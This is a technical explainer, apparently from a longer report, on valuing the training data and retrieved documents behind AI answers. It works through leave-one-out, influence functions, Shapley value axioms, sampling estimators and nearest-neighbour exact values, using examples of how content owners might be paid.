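Yuan and colleagues therefore group passages by fact, and they tested a way to do this automatically. A model reads the passage to be tested and writes down the fact it supplies. A search then finds other passages with the same key words or numbers, and the model checks whether each one states the same fact. Hiding the resulting group had 78% of the additional effect of hiding every copy the researchers had marked. But the method found only about 55% of the pages with copies, and about a third of the pages it picked had none. Without the check, hiding every passage with a matching number or phrase removed three times as much of the document. Only 27% of the additional passages were real copies, because a figure like "41%" can mean different things in different places. If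 these groups determined payments, owners of unrelated pages would collect a share.

Groups are harder still to define for training data, and deleting what looks like a whole group can leave much of the knowledge in place. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia, then retrained it without the sentences behind the facts it had learned. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they would delete every sentence that mentions both names, and sentences that mention only one if that name is not too common. On a multiple-choice test, the original model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports well. The deletions removed only 261 of these. The retrained model may have guessed some of the others from related text, and the filter may have missed some wordings.

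### Faster leave-one-out for retrieved documents

Even n + 1 answers can be too many if a query comes with hundreds of passages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, make the calculation much cheaper by not generating new answers at all. They keep the model's original answer and measure how much less likely the model would be to write it without a given passage:

```
value of i = log p(answer | query, all passages)
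           − log p(answer | query, all passages except i)
```

The model still has to process the text n + 1 times, but Liu and colleagues found several ways to save work:

- Two versions of the input are identical up to the deleted passage, so the model can reuse its calculations for that part. This saves about half of the work in theory, and made the process about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.
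- The small model can also do a first pass, so that the large one only has to score the most promising passages.
- The system can delete whole paragraphs first and then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most.

Together these made the calculation more than 300 times faster, so it took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. A search company could plausibly run it for every query.

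Deleting whole paragraphs before individual sentences assumes that a paragraph's value is close to the sum of its sentences' values. On HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97, but the assumption fails when sentences are redundant. If two sentences in a paragraph state the same fact, each gets a value of zero, even though the paragraph gets a high value. If the two sentences are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs get a value of zero, and the system may discard them before testing their sentences. In general, a fast approximation of leave-one-out also gives redundant sources a value of zero.

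The formula also differs from v in that it measures how strongly a passage supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is good. A page that misled the model would get a high value. To use the formula for payment, we would at least have to combine it with a grade for the answer.

### Influence functions

No such shortcut through the text exists for training data, because the model has already absorbed it. But statisticians have long had ways to estimate the effect of deleting a data point without refitting the model. *Influence functions* are the best known, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) traces them to work by Hampel in 1974 and Cook in 1977. Cook wanted to find the observations that most affect a linear regression. Koh and Liang adapted the method to neural networks in 2017.

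The idea is to work out what happens when a point counts slightly less, and to extrapolate from there to removing it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out the derivation, which goes roughly like this:

1. Train the model once on all n points. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, and at that minimum the slope of the loss is zero.
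2. Reduce the weight of one point, k, by a small amount. Point k now pulls on the parameters a little less, so the slope is no longer zero and the minimum moves.
3. Work out how far it moves by dividing the change in slope by the curvature of the loss. In a steep valley the minimum barely moves, while in a shallow one it moves a long way. With many parameters the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian (H), and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse.
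4. Multiply the movement by the slope of the loss on the test data to see how the test loss changes.

Removing k completely means reducing its weight by 1/n, which gives

```
change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on k)
change in test loss  ≈ (slope of the test loss) · (change in parameters)
```

If the test loss goes up, the point was helping.

A simple example is a model that consists of one number, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. If the loss is half the squared distance from each point, the slope for the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting 10 will lower the average by 6/5, or 1.2. Deleting it actually lowers the average by 1.5, to 2.5. The estimate is too small because the formula extrapolates from the effect of a slight change in the point's weight, but with 1,000 points the error would be about 0.1%.

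According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), influence functions accurately approximate retraining for models like this one, whose loss has a single well-defined minimum, provided that the loss is smooth enough. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) notes that the approximation becomes inaccurate for larger datasets and deeper models.

Deep networks violate nearly every assumption in the derivation. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss also has flat directions, in which changing the parameters doesn't affect it, so the curvature there is zero and H has no inverse. The standard fix is to add a little artificial curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the result no longer estimates the effect of leaving a point out. Finally, a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian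 with a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

One alternative to influence functions is *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the actual training run step by step and calculates how a change in one point's weight would have carried through to the end. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that it tends to work better than influence functions but takes more compute. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate it when training runs for long enough, which may explain why influence functions work on deep networks at all. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and Adam, 2025) avoids inverting H by sampling many parameter settings close to the trained ones and measuring how the losses on different examples vary together. This method scales to models with billions of parameters.

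The points with high scores may not be the ones the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this for three common versions of influence functions, using grammatical patterns and facts that small language models had learned from known sentences. They checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those known sentences. For one pattern, as in "There are few cars", the share was as high as 86%. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it was only 30% in the largest model, while an ordinary keyword search got 100%. For facts, it never exceeded 35%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still indirectly relevant. But an owner whose article states a fact could easily earn less than one whose article only mentions a name from that fact, and the researchers warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation.

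Even a perfect influence function would not account for redundancy. It extrapolates from small changes, so its estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. It therefore misses cases where deleting two copies together reduces performance far more than deleting each one separately.

### Random variation between training runs

Retraining without a data point avoids these approximations, but the result may still be mostly noise, because each run also depends on random choices. A number called the seed fixes these choices. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds that gave test accuracies more than 1 percentage point apart, with the same data and all other settings unchanged. Removing one data point among many thousands will usually change accuracy by much less.

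Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds and deleting a record lowers it by 0.01 points. Measuring this loss with a standard error of 0.005 points would take about 7,200 runs with the record and another 7,200 without it. Using the same seed is unlikely to help much, because removing one record changes which examples the model processes together, and the two runs diverge.

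Noise can hide the effect of much larger deletions too. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model seemed to improve as its training set grew from 2,000 items to 3,000, with an error measure falling from 0.049 to 0.035. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with three new seeds, the average error was about 0.04 at every size. If adding 1,000 items makes no visible difference, leave-one-out is very unlikely to measure the value of a single item.

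According to the 2023 study, most of the difference between seeds reflects the limited size of the test set, and the networks are about equally good on new data. A larger test set should therefore make small effects easier to detect. Valuing larger sources should also help, since a publisher's whole archive is likely to have a bigger effect than a single article.

This problem also arises, in a milder form, with retrieved documents, because both the answer and the grade can vary. Jiang and colleagues had a model judge score the same text three times, with settings meant to remove randomness. For 22% of the checklist items, the three judgments disagreed on at least one subset of the agents. Averaging over repeated grades is realistic here, though, because repeating a grade takes much less compute than repeating a training run.

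### When one source withdraws

Leave-one-out correctly measures what the system loses if one source withdraws and all the others stay. If A's owner blocks an AI company's crawler, the company loses nothing as long as it still has B, so zero is the right value to use in that negotiation. C's owner can credibly threaten a loss of 4. In the library example, the owners of E and F can each credibly threaten a loss of 10, even though the company has only 10 points of value from which to pay them both.

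The values change if owners negotiate together. A and B each add nothing for a company that has the other, but if their owners withheld both, the company would lose 6 points. Publishers whose material overlaps therefore have good reason to license it collectively, which also gives a buyer good reason to negotiate with them one at a time.

For such a negotiation, the deletion also has to match what would happen if the company lost the source. When a page disappears from a search index, the retriever replaces it with the next best result. If that fifth page also gives the bridge's reopening date, the company loses nothing without C, although removing C from the original four documents suggests a loss of 4. The company should therefore delete C from the whole collection and run the search again. For training data, the equivalent is retraining without the owner's archive, which shows what the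 company's next model would lose. The model it already sells stays the same unless the company has to replace it.

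## The Shapley value: averaging over every order of arrival

Leave-one-out gives A and B nothing because it adds each document last, after the other has already supplied the cause of the closure. A would earn 6 points if it were added before B. The Shapley value instead adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Shapley (1967) describes this average in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random".

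### The formula

There are n! orders in which n sources can arrive. If P is the set of sources that arrive before i in a given order, then

```
Shapley value of i = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders of
                     [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]
```

What i adds depends on which sources came earlier, but not on how they were arranged. Many orders therefore repeat the same marginal contribution, and we can group them by coalition. For S to be exactly the set that precedes i, its members must come first, in any of |S|! sequences, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 sources must come after i, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. This gives the second form:

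```
Shapley value of i = sum over all coalitions S without i of
                     |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

With four sources, the Shapley value weights a source's marginal contribution by 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/12 for each of the three single sources, 1/12 for each of the three pairs, and 1/4 for the coalition of all three other sources. Each coalition size therefore has a total weight of 1/4. Leave-one-out puts all of its weight on the largest size.

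Both forms require the score of every coalition. Twenty documents form more than a million coalitions, so larger applications usually have to estimate the values.

### Working out the values by hand

Document D never adds anything and never changes what the others add. We can leave it out and check six orders instead of 24.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
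| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Whichever of A and B arrives first earns the 6 points, and each is first in half of the orders. The values are 3 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D, which add up to 10. The coalition formula also gives A a value of 3. A adds 6 to the empty coalition (weight 1/4) and to C, D and CD (weight 1/12 each). These weights add up to 1/2, and 6 × 1/2 = 3.

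In the library example, E and F each add 0 when they come first and 10 when they come second, so each gets 5. If we add document G, which is worth 10 by itself, G gets 10 and E and F still get 5 each.

The Shapley value also handles overlaps that don't sort the documents into separate groups. If B mentioned the reopening date as well as the cause, it would share the cause with A and the date with C. B would then get 3 + 2 = 5 points, while A would get 3 and C would get 2. Whenever the score is the sum of points for separate facts, the Shapley value splits each fact's points equally among the documents that state it.

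Values can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and one centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. They suspect this was because age is the strongest predictor in the general population, but the healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age. For retrieved documents, Ye and Yoganarasimhan say that negative values are rare and suggest that the platform could drop such a document from that query.

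### Four conditions that leave only one rule

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable compromise among many. The usual case for it is that no other rule meets four conditions at once. Writing φᵢ for the value of source i, the conditions are:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the score of the full set, so the sum of all φᵢ is v(N).
- *Symmetry*: two sources that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
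- *Null player*: a source that never changes the score gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- *Linearity*: if a score is the sum of two scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for the two, so φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

The university lecture notes *The Shapley value* give the standard proof, which breaks the value function into pieces. Each piece assigns a fixed value to every coalition that contains all members of some group T, and zero to every other coalition. The library example has only one piece, which assigns 10 to every coalition that contains both E and F.

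For a single piece, the first three conditions determine every source's value. Sources outside T are null players, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal values, which must add up to the amount of the piece. Each member therefore gets that amount divided by the size of T.

The bridge example has four pieces:

```
v = 6 for A  +  6 for B  −  6 for A and B together  +  4 for C
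```

The third piece is negative because a coalition with both A and B would otherwise score 12 for a fact worth 6. This is the same −6 that measured the pair's redundancy, and splitting it equally between A and B subtracts 3 points from each. By linearity, we can then add up the pieces, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 for A, the same for B, 4 for C and 0 for D.

Any value function breaks into such pieces in exactly one way. To find them, we start with the scores of single sources, then correct for pairs, then for groups of three, and so on. Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore produce the same values. The average over orders meets all four, so it is the only rule that does.

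The conditions don't guarantee that every group of owners will want to take part. In an example from the lecture notes, three players earn 120 together, and the first two could earn 90 without the third. The first two have Shapley values of 45 and 40, which add up to 5 less than they could earn by leaving. Another rule, the least core, is designed to address this problem.

### What happens without each condition

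The first version of Ghorbani and Zou's paper states that any rule meeting its three conditions must equal the Shapley value up to an arbitrary constant. Those conditions omit efficiency, which leaves much more than the scale undetermined. Leave-one-out also meets them, but its values for the bridge documents (0, 0, 4, 0) are not a multiple of the Shapley values (3, 3, 4, 0). The mistake may come from textbook versions of the theorem. The lecture notes also list only three conditions, but they include efficiency in the definition of a rule.

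Without efficiency, the remaining conditions allow a family of rules called *semivalues*. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, state the theorem that every semivalue is a weighted average of a source's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. Leave-one-out is a semivalue, and so is the Banzhaf value, which happens to match the Shapley values on the four bridge documents. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, prove that two semivalues with the same total for every value function must be identical. Requiring the total to be v(N) therefore leaves only the Shapley value.

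Both papers argue that machine learning can do without efficiency, because accuracy isn't money and finding bad data requires only a ranking. That is a good argument when the goal is to clean a dataset, but not when it is to divide a fixed payment.

Each of the other three conditions also rules something out:

- Equal shares meet every condition except null player, because D gets a quarter of the money.
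- Rescaled leave-one-out fails linearity. For E and F's part of the question alone it gives them 5 each, and for G's part alone it gives G 10, but for the whole question it gives all three 6.67.
- A rule that uses one fixed order, such as the order of publication, fails symmetry. If A appeared before B, A gets 6 and B gets nothing.

The table compares these rules with the others discussed so far. "Yes" means that a rule always meets the condition, and "no" means that it can fail to, even if it meets the condition for these four documents.

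| Rule | A | B | C | D | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the document | 4.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Equal shares | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relevance score | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.14 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Crawls, as shares of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | yes | no | no | yes |
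| Links in the answer | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Words in the answer, by link | 7.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| The same, adjusted for position | 8.32 | 0 | 1.68 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out, rescaled to 10 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Leave-one-out by group (A with B) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
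| First to publish (A before B) | 6.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The counting rules satisfy efficiency and linearity because they multiply the total by shares that don't depend on the value function. They fail the null player condition for the same reason. Counting links gives D nothing here, but only because the model didn't link to it.

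Deleting A and B as a group produces the same numbers as the Shapley value, but other groupings break the null player condition. For example, if C and D formed a group, D would get 2 points.

### Whether the Shapley value penalizes redundancy

If m documents state fact X, each gets 6/m points, which is 3 for two documents, 2 for three and 0.6 for ten. When many documents carry the same information, each gets little, so creators paid by Shapley value have a reason to write something new. Ye and Yoganarasimhan say that paying this way "penalizes redundancy", but "penalizes" is misleading because the fact still earns 6 points in total and no copy ever drops to zero.

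The reduction also applies equally to the original and the copy. When B appears, A's owner loses 3 points and B's owner gains 3 for rewriting A. Copying therefore earns less than it would if every copy received the full 6 points, but the rule still rewards it.

The same division applies when extra copies add a little value. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses Shapley values to credit a language model's repeated attempts at a problem. It treats attempts that follow the same line of reasoning as duplicates and proves that they share their joint value equally. With the constants in its formula set to 1, four duplicates are together worth log 5, or about 1.61. Each has a Shapley value of 0.40 and a leave-one-out value of 0.22, so the four leave-one-out values add up to only a little over half of the total.

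Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, treats this sharing as a failure. Suppose two AI models behave identically, and a system scores 1 with either or both of them. Each model has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the operator could delete either one without lowering the score. The paper instead proposes measuring the part of a model's behaviour that no mixture of the other models can reproduce, which is zero for a clone. In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a niche specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, but the new measure ranked the specialist as the most distinctive.

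Whether that counts against the Shapley value depends on what the value is used for. An operator deciding which models to switch off needs to know what each one adds to the rest, which is zero for a clone. Someone dividing the income from the two models can't use zero for both, because then nobody would receive the money the models earn together. According to the paper itself, such methods are for sharing rewards fairly, not for finding units to remove. Its criticism is fair when engineers use Shapley values to prune a system, but it doesn't justify paying nothing for a duplicate.

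Zheng and Raskutti (2026) draw the same distinction in *MinShap*, a paper on choosing input variables for a statistical model. They take the minimum of a source's marginal contributions over all orders instead of the average. For the bridge documents, this gives 0, 0, 4 and 0, the same as leave-one-out. They prove that a source's minimum is zero exactly when its leave-one-out value is zero, as long as a source that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Complementary sources such as E and F break that assumption. Both have a minimum of 0, so an engineer who relied on the minimum would discard the two documents that answer the question.

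Their paper also has an example of one-sided redundancy, which is a harder case for the Shapley value than exact copies. The second of three variables is a noisy version of the first, the third is a noisy version of the second, and the outcome depends directly only on the third. Once the third is known, the first two add nothing. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so the first two variables still get 39% of the total.

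Something similar happens if the bridge answer draws on only two documents: B, which has the cause, and a full report R, which has both the cause and the date. The Shapley values are 3 for B and 7 for R. Linearity explains why B should get anything, since symmetry doesn't apply when R can replace B but B can't replace R. If R contained only the cause, B and R would be duplicates and would get 3 each. Adding the date to R doesn't affect who supplied the cause, so it shouldn't take away B's 3 points.

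Redundancy also affects payment only if the payer can see it. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, examined answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran. They split news articles into single facts and comments and recorded which publishers carried each one. Among the articles retrieved for a query, 86% of the cited items seemed to come from only one publisher. Across all news coverage, only 27% did, and an average of 22.4 publishers carried each cited item. If a retriever returns A but not B, a Shapley calculation on the retrieved documents gives A all 6 points, so the retriever's selection effectively determines who gets paid.

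### Why every order should count equally

Documents don't arrive in a random order. If A appeared on Monday and B, a rewrite of A, appeared on Tuesday, half of the orders in the calculation still put B before A.

Mobius and colleagues show that the choice of order affects how much each publisher earns. In their model, a reader goes through the articles one by one, and each publisher is paid for the new information its article adds. Publishers of the same fact share its value equally if the reading order is random, but the first to publish gets all of it if the order is chronological. Established outlets with large newsgathering operations received 42% of the money under the random order and 46–50% under the chronological one, depending on how the researchers treated publication times. The chronological order also concentrated payments among a few large publishers.

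The main defence of equal weights is that the value function contains no dates. It gives only each coalition's score, and those scores don't distinguish A from B, so favouring one requires outside information. When reliable dates exist, as they often do for news, a payer can reasonably use them and give up symmetry. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) makes a case for relaxing symmetry in valuing training data too, and game theorists have long studied such rules as *weighted values* or *quasi-values*. But publication dates don't show whose work is original. If payment followed publication order, a newsroom that investigated the bridge independently and published an hour after A would get nothing.

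Another justification for the equal split does not involve orders of arrival. The lecture notes describe a condition from the economist Roger Myerson, *balanced contributions*, which requires that removing either of two sources change the other's value by the same amount. Removing B raises A's value from 3 to 6, and removing A raises B's value by the same 3 points. E and F would each lose 5 if the other were removed. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and efficiency.

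### Coalitions that nobody would use

It seems odd that a patient's pay should depend partly on a heart disease model trained on the records of three patients, since no hospital would train such a model. But the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so with 1,000 records about a tenth of the weight falls on coalitions of fewer than 100. Diehl and Wilson found that in this range an analyst with 100 input variables can choose how to score a coalition more or less at will.

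Dropping the small coalitions would bring back the weakness of leave-one-out, though. All of A's 3 points come from coalitions without B, and larger coalitions are more likely to contain a substitute.

Kwon and Zou go further and argue that small coalitions are more informative. As a coalition grows, adding one more data point changes the score less, and the measurement gets noisier. They mislabelled 10% of the points in datasets of 200. Correctly labelled points clearly contributed more than mislabelled ones in small coalitions, but the two groups' contributions overlapped in coalitions of more than about 150 points. Their rule, Beta Shapley, can therefore give small coalitions extra weight, though this means giving up efficiency.

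This is good evidence about finding mislabelled data, but it doesn't show that payments based on tiny coalitions are fair. The objection to tiny coalitions is much weaker for retrieved documents, because a language model can write an ordinary answer from one or two documents.

### Whether linearity is a matter of fairness

Symmetry and null player sound like fairness. Linearity sounds more like bookkeeping, and the lecture notes concede that it is "harder to motivate".

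Ghorbani and Zou justify linearity by noting that a model's score is usually a sum over test cases. If a patient's record has one value for predicting one case and another value for predicting a second, its value for both should be the sum. For retrieved documents, linearity lets a platform value each query separately and add up the results at the end of the month. Without it, owners' incomes could depend on whether the platform did its accounts daily or monthly, which would seem unfair.

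But some scores, such as F1 and the satisfaction of a user who needs a complete answer, aren't sums over test cases. Suppose the bridge answer is worth 10 points if it has both the cause and the date, and 0 otherwise. C then completes the answer in four of the six orders in the earlier table, and A and B do so in one each, so the Shapley values become 6.67 for C and 1.67 each for A and B. The formula is still linear, but we can no longer work out the shares one fact at a time, so this argument for linearity doesn't apply.

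Rejecting linearity doesn't rule out the Shapley value, however, because several other sets of conditions lead to the same rule. One uses Myerson's balanced contributions condition. Peyton Young replaces both linearity and null player with the requirement that a source's value depend only on its own marginal contributions. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace linearity with protection against manipulation: no group of players should be able to increase its total pay by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by making itself less productive. Combined with efficiency, symmetry and null player, this condition is satisfied only by the Shapley value. Young's condition seems to me the easiest to defend to an owner, because it bases pay on what a source adds.

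### The cost of making the data

A's author may have spent six months investigating the bridge, and B's author ten minutes on the rewrite. A and B still get 3 points each, because the value function measures only how much the documents contribute to the answer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge in a footnote that the Shapley value is only one notion of fairness, and that economic value can also depend on the cost of creating the content.

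Subtracting costs from the score doesn't change the outcome. Suppose the investigation cost the equivalent of 5 points and the rewrite cost nothing. By linearity, A's value falls by its own cost, from 3 to −2. A's owner would recover the 5 points and then owe 2, which again leaves 3.

Buyers don't normally pay for effort, and reimbursing costs would reward D's owner for spending a lot on a useless page. But information is a special case because it costs so little to copy. When 22 publishers carry a fact, equal division gives the publisher that uncovered it less than 5% of the fact's value. In the bridge example, A's owner gets 3 points, which don't cover an investigation that cost 5. A first-to-publish rule would give it 6. If A's owner stops investigating, B's owner has nothing to rewrite, and the answer no longer includes the cause of the closure. The Shapley value can't reflect that risk,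 because it divides the value of documents that already exist.

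## Estimating Shapley values for training data

An exact Shapley calculation for training data needs a separate training run for every non-empty coalition. The four bridge documents need 15 models. Twenty sources need just over a million, which would take about two years to train at a minute per model. For the 1,000 patients in Ghorbani and Zou's example, the number of models has 302 digits.

Grouping data points leaves fewer sources to value. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou sorted 60,000 hospital patients into 146 groups by gender, race and age, and valued each group instead of each patient. But 146 sources are still far too many for an exact calculation, so nearly everyone estimates the Shapley values.

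### Sampling orders of arrival

An analyst can estimate Shapley values by using a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the analyst adds the sources one at a time, retrains after each addition, and records the change in score. A source's estimated value is the average of its recorded changes.

Suppose we leave out D and draw three orders for the other bridge documents: first A, C, B, then C, A, B, then B, A, C. A adds 6, 6 and 0, so its estimate is the average, 4. The estimates for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 4, whereas the true values are 3, 3 and 4. The estimates still add up to 10 because the changes along any one order add up to the full score. Sampling error therefore affects how much each owner is paid but not the total. Here it shifts 1 point from B to A. A's estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 after 100 orders and by about 0.1 after 900.

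Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a number of orders that is enough for any bounded score:

```
orders needed = r² ÷ (2ε²) × ln(2n ÷ δ)
```

Here r is the range of possible marginal contributions, ε is the error we will accept, and δ is the chance that any source's value is off by more than ε. With 1,000 records and accuracy as the score, adding a record could change accuracy by anything from −1 to +1, so r is 2. For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 212,000 orders, which means training 212 million models. An error of 0.01 is still large compared with the values themselves, which add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.001. But the formula covers the worst case. In practice, adding one record usually changes accuracy very little, and estimates settle after far fewer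 orders.

### Stopping each order early

Ghorbani and Zou's main estimator, *truncated Monte Carlo Shapley*, cuts the cost of each order. Once the training set is large enough, the change from one more point is smaller than the noise in the score itself. The algorithm stops training at that stage and records zero for every source still to come:

```
repeat until the averages settle:
    put the n sources in random order
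    score = v(empty coalition)
    for each source i in that order:
        if score is within the tolerance of v(N):
            contribution of i = 0
        else:
            train on i and all the sources before it
            contribution of i = new score − score
            score = new score
    update each source's average contribution
```

The analyst sets the tolerance by scoring the same model on many resampled versions of the test set and measuring how much the score varies by chance.

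In the bridge example, the order A, C, B, D reaches the full score of 10 after two documents. B and D then correctly get zero for that order without any more training. The shortcut can give harmful data the wrong value. For example, a mislabelled point that comes after the stop gets zero for that order, even if it would have lowered the score.

If training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, stopping after the first quarter of each order takes only about a sixteenth of the time, because the skipped models are the ones trained on the most data. Ghorbani and Zou found that values from orders cut at a quarter had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with values from complete orders. That is probably accurate enough for finding the worst points, but rather imprecise for setting payments. They also compared their estimates with exact Shapley values and found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995,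 but those datasets had only 4 to 14 points, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the estimator is on 1,000.

### One gradient step per source

Truncated sampling still trains hundreds of models per order. For models that learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, Ghorbani and Zou offer a faster version called *gradient Shapley*. For each order, the algorithm starts from random parameters and takes one gradient step on each data point in turn. The change in the model's score after a step is that point's contribution. Each order requires one pass through the data, plus scoring the model after every step.

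The drawback is that the model is only partly trained, and its score depends on the order of the earlier points as well as on which points they were. On synthetic data, the resulting values still had a correlation of 0.9 or more with those from truncated sampling when the model was a logistic regression, and 0.7 to 0.88 when it was a neural network. For two sets of images with some wrong labels, the correlations were lower, at 0.57 and 0.62.

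### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

K-nearest-neighbour classifiers don't require sampling. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the K training points most similar to it and letting them vote. Training it just means storing the data. Jia and colleagues score a coalition by the share of the K votes that go to the correct label, and they found how to calculate every point's exact Shapley value from a single list of training points sorted by similarity to the new case.

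Number the training points from 1 (nearest to the test case) to n (farthest). Let right(i) be 1 if point i has the test case's label and 0 if it doesn't. Then work inwards from the farthest point:

```
value of n = right(n) ÷ n
value of i = value of i+1
             + [right(i) − right(i+1)] ÷ K × min(K, i) ÷ i
```

The second line compares two neighbours in the list. Swapping point i+1 for point i changes the score only if fewer than K nearer points are already present, because otherwise neither gets a vote. When the swap matters, it changes the score by the difference in their labels divided by K. The last factor, min(K, i) ÷ i, is the probability that fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer points have arrived first.

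With K = 1 and three training points, of which only the second-nearest has the wrong label, the farthest point gets a Shapley value of 1/3. The second-nearest gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6.

| Training point | Label | Shapley value | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | right | 5/6 | 1 |
| 2 | wrong | −1/6 | 0 |
| 3 (farthest) | right | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 1, the score of the full set. Leave-one-out gives zero to both the mislabeled point and the spare correct one. Their Shapley values differ because point 2, the mislabeled one, lowers the score in one of the six orders, when it is added after point 3 and before point 1.

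Because Shapley values are linear, we can average the values from many test cases. Most of the computation is sorting, so the method scales to huge datasets. Jia and colleagues ran it on up to 10 million points and found it up to a thousand times faster than sampling. But when each owner supplies many points, the number of steps in the exact calculation grows with the number of owners to the power K, so 1,000 owners and K = 5 would require on the order of 10¹⁵ steps.

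This speed made the method popular. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) quotes recent studies that call it the most practical technique for large-scale data. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, replaced the score with one that better reflects how nearest-neighbour classifiers perform. The new version was better at detecting mislabelled data on most datasets.

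But the values are exact only for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and people often use them in place of the values for some other model. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 British health centres for ten cancer prediction tasks under three models. The rank correlation between the nearest-neighbour and logistic regression values averaged 0.32, and for one cancer it was −0.17. Exact nearest-neighbour values could therefore be a worse guide to the values for another model than a rough estimate made with that model.

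### In-Run Data Shapley

Unlike the methods above, *In-Run Data Shapley*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, values data for one particular model while that model is training. It works like this:

1. Training consists of many small updates, each on a batch of examples. At each update, consider a small game in which the sources are the examples in the batch.
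2. The score of a coalition is how much the loss on some validation data would fall if the update used only that coalition. The starting point is wherever the real run has got to.
3. Calculate each example's Shapley value in this small game.
4. Add up each example's values over all the updates. Linearity guarantees that this gives the Shapley value for the sum of the small games.

Trying every subset of every batch would be far too slow, so Wang and colleagues approximate the fall in loss. The updates are small, and a small change in loss is roughly the slope of the loss times the distance moved:

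```
first-order value of z in one update
    = step size × (slope of the validation loss) · (slope of the loss on z)
```

An example gets credit when it pushes the parameters in the direction that also helps the validation data. (The signs here make helpful examples positive. The paper's formulas have them the other way round, though its experiments treat positive values as helpful.) A more accurate version subtracts a term for the curvature H:

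```
second-order value of z
    = first-order value
      − ½ × step size² × (slope of the loss on z) · H · (sum of the slopes for the batch)
```

Computing a separate slope for every example would normally slow training down a lot. But within a layer of the network, each slope is the product of two smaller quantities that training already calculates, and the method uses those instead of building the full slopes. The first-order version takes hardly any longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long.

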